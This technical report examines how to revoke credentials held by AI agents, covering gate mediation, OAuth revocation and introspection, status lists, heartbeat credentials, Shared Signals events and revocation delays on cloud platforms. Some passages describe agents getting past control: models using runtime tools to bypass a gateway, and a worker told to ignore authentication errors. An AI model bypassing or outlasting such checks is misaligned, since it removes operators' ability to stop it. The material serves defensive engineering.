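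Khan also verified a model of the gate's decision rules. One proof covers requests that arrive one at a time. A model checker then examined every possible order of events for small numbers of runs and actions, up to 74.8 million states, and a further proof extended the result to any number. To compare the model with the actual program, Khan ran both on 12 million random operations and found no difference. Another tool checked the program itself with two threads competing for the gate. Khan presents the match between program and model as tested, not proved. Random testing and model checking each exposed a bug, one of which could have released an action twice.

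### Complete mediation and how it fails

Khan's proofs show that the gate returns the right answer when a tool queries it, but not that every tool does so. That condition, called complete mediation, also applies to brokers. For agents, Surapani and colleagues interpret it as checking every tool call instead of issuing one broad credential at the start. Zhou and Zhang note that this is hard to achieve because one agent action may affect several tools, other agents and outside services.

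An agent can bypass the gateway's check by using its runtime's built-in tools. Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent runtimes but left their own shell, file and web tools enabled. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. Kodathala's software now includes a program that scans the runtime's settings and reports an error if such tools are enabled.

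Credentials already on the machine cause the same problem. If an old copy of the monitoring key remains in a configuration file, C can use it directly, even after the company deletes C's grant at the broker. A company should replace a key when moving it into a broker, so that forgotten copies stop working.

Network routes need similar attention. Khan compares several ways to force a tool's actions through the gate:

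| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Every tool that the developer wraps | Any tool that the developer forgets |
| Program that scans the code | Direct calls to known tools outside the wrapper | Calls chosen while the program runs, and third-party code |
| Isolated network where only the gate is reachable | All network traffic from the tool | Shared files, shared memory and local messages between programs |
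| Operating-system filter on outgoing connections | Connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Shared files, shared memory and local messages between programs |
| Operating-system limits on local operations | File writes, shared memory and local connections | A tool that exploits a flaw in the operating system |

With the wrapper alone, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap fails open, and its actions go ahead unnoticed. With either network restriction, it fails closed, and its first attempt to connect produces an error the developer can see. Khan confirmed this for five frameworks in the isolated network. If tools can reach only the gate's address, something at that address, such as a broker, has to forward the calls the gate releases.

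The broker must also be out of the agent's reach. Yu and colleagues place the boundary around every component the model's output can steer, including the runtime, the tool clients and the agent's memory, and require the broker to stay outside it. Like the issuer, the broker therefore needs its own administrator and its own machine, where C cannot install software.

An attacker who controls the broker while it is making a call can read the credentials it has unlocked. SUDP's security proof assumes that nobody compromises the broker's memory while a grant is valid, so the longer a standing grant lasts, the longer it relies on that assumption. Running the broker in hardware that protects its memory reduces this risk. If an attacker does compromise the broker, the company has to cancel every stored credential at the service that issued it, because deleting grants no longer revokes access.

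A broker outage is more likely than a takeover, and it affects every agent that depends on the broker. Khan requires the wrapper to refuse actions when it cannot reach the gate, because otherwise agents could bypass the gate during an outage. In tests, actions stopped when Khan killed the gate, and after a restart the gate still refused to repeat an action it had already released. If the middle of the gate's saved log is damaged, the gate will not start until an operator repairs the log. Refusing actions during an outage is sensible for payments, but it would also block B's urgent security repairs. The company needs another way to make those repairs, such as an engineer with a separate account. Giving C a direct key during the outage would restore service faster, but the key would still work after the broker came back, and deleting C's grants would not cancel it.

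## How a credential stops being accepted: expiry, lookup and heartbeats

A broker holds the real credential, so it can refuse an agent's next request. An agent that holds its own token loses access only once every verifier has stopped accepting the token. A verifier does so when the token expires, when a lookup shows that the issuer has cancelled it or, in a newer design, when a regular signal called a heartbeat stops.

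### Calculating the revocation delay

The revocation delay, D, is the sum of four terms:

D = R + P + L + ε

- R is the time the operator's decision takes to reach the issuer.
- P is the time the issuer's change takes to spread to the servers that answer verifiers.
- L is how long the slowest verifier goes on relying on what it already has, either an unexpired signed token or a saved answer.
- ε is the error between the clocks involved.

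Suppose the company decides to revoke A's 60-minute signed token 10 minutes after issue. Verifiers that check only the token's signature and contents don't receive the decision, so P does not apply. If the decision takes 2 minutes to reach the issuer, L is the remaining 48 minutes and D is 50 minutes. If a verifier's clock is a minute slow, D is 51 minutes.

Renewal can lengthen the delay further. If A uses its refresh token during those 2 minutes, it gets a new 60-minute token, and D becomes 62 minutes. The company should therefore block A's refresh token before dealing with the access tokens.

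If the verifier caches each lookup result for 60 seconds, L is at most 60 seconds. The largest term is now the 2 minutes it takes to reach the issuer, so an alarm that blocks A automatically would save more time than a shorter cache lifetime.

The table omits R so that it compares only the methods. Its status list entry is based on the assumption that the issuer publishes a new list every 5 minutes and verifiers keep each copy for 10 minutes.

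| What the verifier checks | Longest delay | What sets the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of a 60-minute token, 10 minutes old | 50 minutes | Remaining lifetime |
| Signature of a 5-minute token, just issued | 5 minutes | Remaining lifetime |
| Lookup at the issuer, answer saved for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | Age of the saved answer |
| Lookup at the issuer for every request | Until the next request | Spread of the change among the issuer's servers |
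| Downloaded status list | 15 minutes | Publishing interval plus age of the copy |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, accepted for 30 | 41 seconds, with a clock error of 1 second | Age limit, interval and clock error |

D starts at the decision, so the time the company spends noticing the planted instructions comes on top.

### Asking the issuer to cancel a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the IETF specification often called RFC 7009, defines the standard request for cancelling an OAuth token. The client sends the token and its own client credentials to a revocation address at the issuer. The issuer checks the credentials, confirms that it issued the token to this client, and invalidates the token.

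The standard was written for clients that revoke tokens they no longer need, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and its text states that it does not generally aim to counter token theft. Here the client is A's runtime, which will not send the revocation request if it is compromised. The company can send the request in its place only if it has A's client credentials and a copy of the token. The standard mentions that users may withdraw grants and that issuers may invalidate tokens to deal with threats, but it defines no request for either, so the company needs an administrator's control at the issuer.

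Cancelling one token does not necessarily cancel the others that came from the same grant. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. When a client revokes a refresh token, an issuer that supports both should also invalidate the access tokens from that grant. When a client revokes an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid. If a company cancels only A's access token, A could use its refresh token to get a new one a second later.

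The issuer's reply is also weak evidence that a token has been cancelled. The issuer returns the same success code for a token it has cancelled and for one it does not recognise, so a script that submits a truncated token appears to have worked. If the issuer returns a 503 code (service unavailable), the client must assume the token still exists.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require the issuer to invalidate the token immediately. They acknowledge that some servers may receive notice of the change later than others, but set no limit on the delay. A verifier that checks signatures locally receives notice only through a separate channel from the issuer. No standard for that channel existed in 2013, but event notification now provides one.

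They describe short-lived access tokens as an alternative, which sets an upper limit on L. Cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 raises the number of renewals from 24 to 288 a day for each token. An issuer outage of more than 5 minutes would then stop every agent that depends on these tokens.

### Looking up a token at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the lookup as RFC 7662. The verifier sends the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection and proves its own identity, so that outsiders cannot test guessed tokens. The reply has one compulsory field, "active", which is true or false. True generally means that this issuer created the token, the user has not revoked it, and it is within its validity period. The issuer may also include the client, the user, the permissions and the expiry time.

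The issuer should not give the reason a token is inactive, so the deployment service cannot determine from the reply whether C's token has expired or the company has revoked it. C's runtime may treat the refusal as an ordinary expiry and request a new token, which is another reason to block renewal first.

An issuer can answer lookups for signed tokens as well as opaque ones, so a service can use lookups for only some requests. The deployment service could check only the signature when C asks for a server's status, and look up the token before every installation. Most requests would then not involve the issuer, but revocation would still take effect before the next installation.

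Verifiers may cache lookup answers, but not past the token's expiry time. If C makes 100 requests a minute, a 60-second cache reduces 100 lookups to one, but a revoked token can keep working for up to 60 seconds. Richer leaves the cache duration to the system's designers and notes that they can turn caching off in highly sensitive environments.

### Fail open or fail closed

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, compared failing open with failing closed in a simulation of 1,000 gateways that check agents' tool calls. When they blocked the operator's path to 20% of the gateways, a lookup that failed closed lost 20% of its availability for legitimate work, while one that failed open permitted every call it could not check. Both versions needed 600 messages per gateway, compared with 12 for heartbeats. The simulation used simplified models of each design, so its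 figures are a more reliable guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size.

The company can choose whether to fail open or closed for each kind of action. If the deployment service cannot reach the issuer, it can refuse installations and still let C read a server's status, because a wrong installation does more harm than a wrong reading. It can also fail open for a limited time, for example by accepting its last saved answer for 10 minutes after losing contact. Short outages then don't interrupt work, and an attacker who cuts the connection gains at most 10 minutes. The limit has to be in the service's settings before the outage, since nobody can send it a revocation during the outage.

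### Status lists

A status list lets a verifier check many tokens with one download. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a format in which the issuer gives each token a position in a long row of bits and writes that position and the list's address into the token. To revoke a token, the issuer changes the bits at its position and publishes a newly signed list. A verifier fetches the list, checks its signature and reads the value at the token's position. One bit per token is enough for "valid" and "invalid", and two bits leave room for "suspended".

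At one bit each, the statuses of a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression. The verifier can keep checking tokens against its saved copy when the issuer is down. The saved copy also keeps the issuer from learning which token the verifier is checking, whereas a lookup would reveal it. This privacy matters more for a citizen's digital identity card than for C's installations.

The drawback is a longer delay, which depends on how often the issuer publishes the list and how long verifiers keep their copies. The IETF draft recommends that each list state a maximum caching time, after which verifiers should fetch a fresh copy. That wording does not strictly forbid using an old copy.

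The review of the draft also covered failing open. A January 2026 version said that a verifier should reject a token whose position lies outside the list. Orie Steele, a reviewer, asked why this was not a strict requirement and what it could mean to accept a token whose status nobody can determine. He withdrew his objection later that month, after the text was revised. The IETF's steering group approved the document on 4 June 2026, and it then went to the editors for publication, according to the history of *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026). An IETF summary counts at least six implementations and notes that the European Union's digital identity wallet is waiting for the final text.

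### What happened with web certificates

Browser makers have faced the same choices for more than 25 years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, the browser is the verifier, and a certificate authority is the issuer. If a site's private key leaks, the authority revokes the certificate, and browsers need a way to detect the revocation.

The early method was the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of cancelled certificates that the browser downloaded. Looker and colleagues note that such lists scale poorly. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead asked the authority about one certificate, much as a service checks a token by introspection. But the authority could then see which sites people were visiting, and each connection depended on its servers.

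Browser makers did not want a failed revocation check to block a website. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that browsers either skipped the check or did it in a way that gave no security benefit. Loading the site when the check gets no answer gives little protection, because an attacker who can intercept the connection to the website can usually also block the request to the certificate authority.

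One remedy, called stapling, was for the website to fetch a recent signed answer from the authority and attach it to the connection. This solved the privacy problem but gave the browser older information. A site could also request a certificate with an instruction called Must Staple, which tells browsers to refuse the connection if the answer is missing. Few sites did this. Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that site owners did not want their availability to depend on a server they did not control.

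Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority by number of certificates, was answering about 12 billion OCSP requests a day, or 140,000 a second, according to Feisty Duck. In *Ending OCSP*, Let's Encrypt said it planned to drop the OCSP address from new certificates on 7 May 2025. It switched the service off on 6 August and now publishes revocations only through CRLs. Its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) gives privacy as the main reason for ending the service.

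Revocation lists have become more practical because browsers no longer need to download them from each certificate authority. In CRLite (2017), for example, a central service compresses the revocations and pushes them to browsers, which check certificates locally. Liu and colleagues also mention Clubcards (2025), a design for making such data smaller.

The other change is towards shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last six days. According to heise online's *Let's Encrypt*, they contain no address for checking revocation because revocation has been so unreliable. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Changes to Let’s Encrypt Certificates* announced their general availability as an opt-in choice and set out a move to 45-day certificates to comply with new industry rules. In October 2026, Let's Encrypt was running 64-day certificates in its test environment.

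Online checks may still work for the company's agents despite this history. Browsers must handle millions of websites, and users blame them when a page will not load. The company has one issuer and a few dozen services, all of which it can configure to refuse requests when a check fails. The browsers' experience is more relevant to D's hosting provider and other outside services, which have no reason to accept outages caused by the company's issuer. Six days would also be far too long for C's certificate, since a thief could do a great deal with deployment rights in an afternoon. Certificates for running programs can have much shorter lifetimes because the programs can renew them automatically.

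### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

Stapling requires the holder of a credential to present a recent statement that the credential is still valid. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that start other agents. The parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and its child agents must attach a recent heartbeat whenever they prove their identity. When the parent stops signing, the children lose access, even if no revocation message reaches them or the verifiers.

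Suppose A starts a helper agent to test new builds. Each agent has three keys:

- an identity key pair, with which it signs its proofs
- a heartbeat key pair, derived from the identity key, with which it signs only heartbeats
- a derivation key, also derived from the identity key, from which it computes its children's identity keys

When A creates the helper, it puts the hash value H(hpk ‖ id) in the helper's credential, where hpk is A's public heartbeat key and id is the helper's name. This ties the helper to A, so another agent's heartbeat won't work. The rest of the protocol consists of three algorithms:

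1. To generate a heartbeat, A divides time into intervals of length Δh and computes the number of the current one, epoch = ⌊t/Δh⌋. It signs H(hpk ‖ epoch) with its heartbeat key, which gives a signature σ, and sends the result to its children.
2. To prove its identity, the helper receives a random challenge c from the verifier. It signs c ‖ epoch ‖ σ with its own identity key and returns this signature with its credential and the heartbeat.
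3. To verify the proof, the verifier subtracts the heartbeat's epoch from the current one and rejects the proof if the difference is greater than Wmax/Δh, where Wmax is the maximum age. It then checks A's signature, the value in the credential and the helper's signature.

For the third step, the verifier needs only its clock and a saved copy of A's public heartbeat key. It does not have to contact the issuer or A.

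The delay is at most Wmax + Δh + ε. With a 10-second interval and a maximum age of 30 seconds, a verifier accepts a heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, so a heartbeat for seconds 1,000 to 1,010 works until second 1,040. The helper keeps its access for almost 40 seconds if the company stops A just after second 1,000, or 31 seconds if it stops A at second 1,009. A verifier clock that is 1 second slow adds another second, so the bound is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. Deochake measured a delay of 70 seconds with a verifier clock 30 seconds behind.

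### What the tests found

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, tested the design by killing an orchestrator that had started five GPT-4o-mini worker agents, which were making tool calls continuously. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 further calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had 3,555 seconds left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The test's settings gave a bound of 20 seconds, about half that of the recommended settings.

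Both groups made about four calls a second until they lost access or the observation ended. At that pace, workers could make about 165 calls in 41 seconds, almost as many as the OAuth workers made during the observation. Heartbeats make a large difference only over longer periods: the OAuth workers could have made roughly 14,000 calls in the full hour. For an agent that installs software or makes payments, even 48 calls may be too many.

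In another test, a worker was instructed to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The model did so, but the verifier refused all ten attempts it made after the heartbeat expired. Deochake also built a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, and killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

The design fails closed, so lost heartbeats can lock out a legitimate agent. In a simulation of 100 children with the recommended settings, it wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when 10% of heartbeats were randomly lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. The rates are low because a child that already has a heartbeat loses access only after missing four in a row. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the rate at 10% loss to 0.01%.

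But real losses often happen at the same time. If A's connection to its helpers fails for 40 seconds, all of them lose access at once. In a second simulation, agents passed heartbeats on to randomly chosen peers. With three peers each, 10.8% of attempts failed because about 11 of the 100 agents were cut off from the rest. No attempts failed with five peers each.

A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance to cover short interruptions, but these keep working after the parent stops. A helper holding three future heartbeats could keep its access for another 30 seconds, which raises the bound from 41 seconds to 71.

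### Weaknesses of the heartbeat design

Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth (3,600 seconds divided by 40), assuming one-hour tokens and verifiers that never consult the issuer. The improvement is 7.5-fold over five-minute tokens and only 1.5-fold over a lookup cached for 60 seconds. A lookup on every request is faster than heartbeats as long as the issuer responds. Heartbeats are most useful when the issuer is down, because verifiers can still distinguish agents whose parent is active from those whose parent has stopped. With lookups, verifiers would have to accept or reject them all.

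The design also relies on every verifier checking the heartbeat. Deochake suggests adding the heartbeat data to ordinary signed tokens and letting them last 24 hours, since the heartbeat limits their use. A service that has not been updated would check only the signature and expiry, so it would accept a revoked agent for up to 24 hours instead of one hour. Until every service checks heartbeats, the company should keep its tokens short-lived.

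In a longer chain, stopping one agent may not cut off every agent below it. Suppose A starts a coordinator, which starts a worker, and the company then stops A. The coordinator can no longer prove its identity, but it still has its heartbeat key. If it keeps signing heartbeats, the worker's proof will pass, because the paper's verification algorithm checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat. Deochake mentions that the number of signature checks grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that the 49-agent test checked every level, but the paper gives no algorithm for doing so. To cut off a whole branch, an operator needs verifiers that check a heartbeat from every agent above the one making the request.

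The algorithms have two further gaps. First, a parent revokes only one child by no longer sending it heartbeats, but all the parent's children use the same heartbeat. The revoked child can therefore get it from a sibling, or may receive it automatically if peers relay heartbeats. Second, the printed algorithm rejects only heartbeats that are too old. A compromised parent could sign one dated a year ahead, and verifiers that followed the algorithm exactly would accept it until then. In Deochake's tests, the software did reject future-dated heartbeats, so it evidently includes a check that the printed algorithm omits.

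Whether the method is independent of the model runtime depends on where the signing happens. Deochake assumes that the parent's heartbeat key is in a secure enclave, which is hardware that uses a key without revealing it. The identity key must be there too, because anyone who has it can recompute the heartbeat key. The enclave only prevents the keys from being copied, so a compromised runtime can still request signatures for as long as it is active.

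In Deochake's deployment plan, the orchestrator runs the heartbeat loop itself, so the operator has to stop the orchestrator to end the heartbeats. Revocation therefore depends on the runtime again. The company could instead have a separate service, with its own administrator, hold A's heartbeat key and sign for A. The company could then end the heartbeats while A was still running, and A's helpers would lose access within 41 seconds whether or not A cooperated.

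## Telling other systems: revocation signals and the delays of deployed platforms

The company's issuer can answer lookups from the company's own services. But C's token for D came from the hosting provider's issuer, so changes to the company's own records don't affect it. To end C's access at D, someone has to notify the provider. South found that OAuth works well for agents within one trust domain but may fall short when they cross into another.

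The main standard for such messages is the Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation approved in September 2025 together with two sets of event definitions. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions and credentials already in use, and RISC covers changes to accounts, such as a hijacking. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* called the three specifications the first global standards of their kind. Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote the specifications, says in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that they took more than six years and involved tens of companies.

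### From subscription to signed event

The framework has a transmitter, here the company's issuer, and a receiver, here the hosting provider. As Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, describe it, a revocation reaches the provider in five steps:

1. The provider downloads the transmitter's settings, which include the address of its public keys.
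2. The provider asks the transmitter to create a stream, and lists the event types it wants and how it wants to receive them. The transmitter replies with the types it will actually send.
3. The provider adds the subjects it wants to hear about, such as C, unless the transmitter includes all subjects by default.
4. When the company cuts off C, the transmitter signs an event and delivers it.
5. The provider checks the event, acknowledges it and decides what to do.

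The receiver has to start this process. The company can offer a stream, but it cannot subscribe the provider to it.

The signed message is called a Security Event Token. It names the issuer, intended receiver, subject and type of event, and has its own identifier. A shared transaction number can link several events with the same cause, such as the end of C's session and the revocation of its certificate. The message has no expiry time, which helps prevent software from treating it as an access token.

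Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight event types. Four are useful for agents:

| Event | What it reports | Possible use for C |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | Every session that fits the description has ended | End C's access at D |
| Credential change | Someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential | Report the revocation of C's certificate, by serial number |
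| Token claims change | A value inside a token is out of date | Reduce C's role from installer to reader |
| Risk level change | The risk from a subject is now low, medium or high | Warn the provider while the company is still investigating |

The other four concern the strength of a login, the state of a device, and sessions that have started or are in use. Most of the examples describe people logging in, although the framework also allows "robotic" subjects. The list of credential types doesn't include API keys, so two companies that want to report a revoked key have to agree on a name for that credential type.

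### Naming the right subject

How an event describes its subject determines how much access it ends. The framework can identify a single signed token by its issuer and number, which would let the company withdraw the token C uses for A's work without affecting the one it uses for B's. A description can also combine several fields, such as a user, a device and a customer organisation. In a session-revoked event, a combined description covers every session that matches all its fields, so an event that names only the organisation would end the sessions of all that organisation's agents.

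Products may not support the more precise forms. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, sets the minimum requirements for products to work together, which include only two ways of naming the subject of a revocation event: an e-mail address, or an issuer's name paired with that issuer's identifier for the subject. The second form can identify C, but it cannot distinguish A's work from B's unless C has a separate identity for each.

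The draft also lets a product choose among three uses: ending sessions, reporting credential changes and reporting device compliance. A transmitter that supports only device compliance and a receiver that supports only ended sessions would both conform to the profile but have no events to exchange.

SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes an existing commercial transmitter that sends session-revoked events when an identity's attributes change in specified ways. A company could use the transmitter for agents if it records each agent as an identity and changes the relevant attribute when it wants to cut the agent off.

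### Push, poll and what the receiver has to do

With push delivery, the transmitter sends each event to an address at the receiver. The receiver checks that the event is authentic and intended for it, and that it accepts this kind of event from this sender. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) says the receiver should then store the event and immediately return a 202 code, before processing the event further. The code therefore confirms that the event has arrived, but C may still have access to D when the company's issuer receives the code.

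With poll delivery, the transmitter queues events until the receiver asks for them. By default, the transmitter holds the request open until it has an event to send, so polling can be almost as fast as pushing. If the receiver instead polls every 5 minutes and requests an immediate answer, polling can add up to 5 minutes to the delay. For polling too, *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* recommends that receivers acknowledge events before acting on them.

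Both delivery standards state that these messages "are not commands" and that receivers may ignore any that are not relevant to them. The framework leaves it up to each deployment whether to treat an event as information or as an order to enforce, and CAEP sets no deadline.

| Stage | What the receiver must do | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Check the event and acknowledge it if valid | How to store it |
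| Identifying the subject | Make a best effort to process the whole description, and discard the event if it cannot process a part marked critical | How to match the subject to its own accounts and tokens |
| Action | Nothing specific | Whether to end access, and how soon |
| Afterwards | Tolerate repeated events, and events about subjects it has removed | Whether to report what it did |

Companies can fill these gaps by contract. The hosting provider could promise to cancel C's tokens within 60 seconds of a session-revoked event and to send confirmation. Without such a promise, a provider can follow the specifications and still let C redirect customer traffic.

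### A delivered event that changed nothing

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a revocation event reaches a receiver but is not passed on. They ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server with an experimental Shared Signals transmitter, on a network of 16 machines. Keycloak pushed each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it to four gateways that checked agents' tool calls. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

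That receiver still stored the event and returned a 202 code, so the transmitter had no sign of a problem. The receiver's four gateways kept accepting calls. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of the 225 test calls created a file or a database record after the revocation. A repeat on newly built machines gave the same result. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. The share, about half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers, so it does not indicate how often this fault occurs in practice.

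Another test used an agent running GPT-4.1 mini, which could react to each refusal. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and all of them failed. With the fault in place, the gateways allowed all 344 of its further calls, which made 145 changes.

Polling did not fix the fault, because an acknowledged event is no longer waiting for delivery. Liu and colleagues propose that each gateway send a receipt once it has blocked the agent, and that a monitor independently check for effects during a fixed period. They tested eight cases, of which only one was a complete revocation. A rule based on the receiver's storage classified all eight as complete, a rule based on the gateways' receipts classified six as complete, and the full check identified the correct one. The researchers devised the cases themselves, but the first result follows from the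 design, because a receiver's stored copy of an event contains no information about the receiver's gateways.

### Asking for revocation directly

In two other drafts, the sender requests a particular action from the receiving organisation. Global Token Revocation, an Internet-Draft by Aaron Parecki of the identity company Okta, lets an authorised outside system send an issuer a request to cut off a user. The request identifies the user, so the caller does not need a copy of any token. The issuer must revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. It should also cancel the user's access tokens, although the draft allows for cases where this is not technically possible.

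The draft distinguishes between accepting a request and completing it, and allows a notice on completion. As Liu and colleagues point out, this notice covers the issuer's work and does not require evidence from the services that check tokens. The request also covers everything the user has, so if the hosting provider treated C as a user, one request would end C's work for both A and B. Version 06, dated February 2026, expired in August after six months, so a company planning to build on the draft should check for a later version.

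OpenID Provider Commands, an OpenID Foundation draft, goes further by letting an identity provider send a signed command to a service, which carries it out and replies with the result. One command ends all of an account's sessions, and a stronger one also withdraws the access the account has given to other applications. Other commands apply to a whole customer organisation.

This is closer to what the company wants from D's provider, because the reply concerns the action itself. But it works only if the provider keeps accounts for the company's agents and accepts the company as their identity provider. A provider that issues C's token under its own customer account may do neither.

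### Who has to tell D's company

Suppose the company discovers the planted instructions and wants D to stop serving requests that began with A. C has only one token for D, so the provider cannot refuse A's requests without refusing all of C's. The company can stop C from forwarding A's requests, if it still trusts C, or have the provider cut C off completely.

If the company cuts C off, the company's issuer should send the provider a session-revoked event that names C, and a credential-change event if it has also revoked C's certificate. The provider's event receiver then has to inform the provider's issuer, which must cancel C's token and refuse to issue another, and D, which must close any open connection and drop any saved lookup result. D may also have passed C's request to other agents inside the provider's network, and only the provider can find and stop them.

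If the provider never subscribed, the company's issuer has nowhere to send the event. The company still has several options:

- Send the provider's issuer the standard OAuth revocation request, if a broker holds C's token and client credentials.
- Revoke C's certificate. This helps only if D requires the certificate and the provider checks whether it is still valid.
- Block C's network connection to D. This takes effect without the provider's help but does not stop a thief who is using the token from elsewhere.
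- Ask the provider's support staff to cut C off by hand.

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that connected organisations have no standard way to receive a revocation signal, but the Shared Signals specifications had been final for about six months when the article appeared. Kolhe also works for Okta, which sells products for this problem. The argument is stronger on practice. After attackers stole tokens from the Salesloft Drift chat agent in August 2025, Drift revoked its credentials three days before Cloudflare, an affected customer, received notice. A standard helps only organisations that set up a signal stream before an incident, so the company's contract with the provider should require either a subscription to one or a short token lifetime.

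### How long large platforms take

On a single large platform, one company runs both the issuer and most of the verifiers, so it can send revocation signals through its own channels. The lifetimes and delays below come from the platforms' 2025 documentation and one independent test. The companies can change these figures, so an operator should check them before relying on them.

| Platform and credential | Lifetime | How to revoke early | Stated or measured delay |
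|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, temporary role session | 15 minutes to 12 hours, usually 1 hour | Deny all requests from sessions that began before a set time | No stated limit |
| Amazon Web Services, permanent access key | No expiry | Deactivate or delete the key | About 4 seconds in an independent test |
| Microsoft Entra, ordinary access token | 60 to 90 minutes | Block renewal | Until the token expires |
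| Microsoft Entra, user token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 28 hours | Disable the account or revoke its sessions | Up to 15 minutes |
| Microsoft Entra, workload token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 24 hours | Disable or delete the workload's identity | Near real time, for Microsoft Graph only |
| Google Cloud, service account token | 1 hour, or up to 12 if the customer allows it | Remove the account's permissions | Usually 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more |
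| Google Cloud, service account key | No expiry by default | Delete the key | Tokens already obtained with the key continue to work |
| GitHub, app installation token | 1 hour | Send a revocation request with the token, or suspend the app | No stated limit |

**Amazon Web Services.** A program on Amazon's cloud usually gets temporary credentials by assuming a role, which is a named set of permissions. An administrator cannot cancel these credentials, but the "revoke active sessions" button attaches a rule to the role that denies every request from sessions that began before a cut-off time. Amazon sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future, to catch sessions that start while the rule is spreading through its systems.

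The button affects everyone who uses the role, so the company should give C separate roles for A's work and B's. C could still start a new session after the cut-off unless the company removes C's right to assume the role.

In late 2025 the security company OFFENSAI reported that an access key kept working for about 4 seconds after it was deleted. That is enough time for an automated attacker with administrative rights to create another key. The operator should therefore delete the key and also remove the right to create keys, at a level of the account that the attacker cannot change.

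**Microsoft Entra**, an identity service, uses continuous access evaluation to notify services such as Exchange when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. Those services then reject the user's token, even if it has not expired, and send the client back to Entra, which refuses to issue a new one. Microsoft says the delay for these events is at most 15 minutes.

In exchange, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours when both the client and the service support the feature. Clients then renew tokens less often and depend less on Entra being available, but if a notification is lost, a revoked token could stay valid for much longer than an ordinary token would.

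This feature is more limited for agents than for people. For workloads, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business data, and excludes identities that Microsoft manages for customers. If C used Entra to call the company's own deployment service, it would have an ordinary token, which the service could accept for up to 90 minutes after issue.

In Google Cloud, a service account is an identity for a program, and a key lets the program obtain tokens for that account. Deleting a leaked key does not cancel the tokens a thief has already obtained with it. To stop those tokens, the company has to disable the service account or remove its permissions, which also cuts off every legitimate program that uses the account. Changes to permissions usually take about 2 minutes to spread, but changes to group membership can take hours, so removing C from a group could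 take much longer to work than removing C's permissions directly.

GitHub apps use tokens that last an hour. A request to revoke a token must include the token itself, as in standard OAuth. An administrator who doesn't have a copy can instead suspend the app, which blocks all its access to the organisation's code.

Most of these figures are the companies' own statements, and they measure different things. Microsoft's 15 minutes is an upper limit for a notification, while Google's 2 minutes is a typical time for a change to spread. An operator can get a more useful number by revoking a test agent's access while it makes a request every second, and measuring how long the requests keep succeeding.

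### Lost events

A stream can fail without anyone noticing, because weeks may pass between revocations. In the framework of Tulshibagwale and colleagues, a transmitter may pause or disable a stream. It should keep events that occur during a pause and send them later, but it may drop some. It keeps no events while a stream is disabled.

A transmitter can also set a time limit for inactivity. On a push stream, the receiver counts as active only when it calls the transmitter's stream management interface, so a hosting provider that accepts every event but makes no such call within the limit could still have its stream paused, disabled or deleted.

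The transmitter must announce a pause or a shutdown before it happens. The receiver can also request a verification event at any time by sending a random value, which the transmitter has to return through the stream. If the provider does this every 10 minutes and raises an alarm when no reply arrives, it will discover a broken stream soon after the failure. The framework only recommends that transmitters offer this test, but the draft interoperability profile requires it.

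A successful test shows that events can reach the receiver, but it does not cover the connection from there to the gateways, which failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The provider could test the whole path by regularly revoking a dummy agent and checking that D refuses it.

Retries are another weak point. The push standard lets each transmitter decide whether to resend an event after an unclear failure, and the poll standard lets a transmitter discard events that go uncollected for too long. For revocations, the company should keep resending the event until the receiver acknowledges it, and alert a person if no acknowledgement arrives. Resending does no harm, since the receiver must respond to a repeated event as if it were new.

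### Forged and abusive requests

A false revocation could shut down B's urgent security repairs, so receivers have to check who sent each revocation. The interoperability profile of Tulshibagwale and colleagues requires every event to be signed with a key of at least 2,048 bits. The push standard also requires the receiver to check that it expects events from that sender about that issuer and subject. The hosting provider should therefore accept the company's events about the company's own agents and reject any about another customer's.

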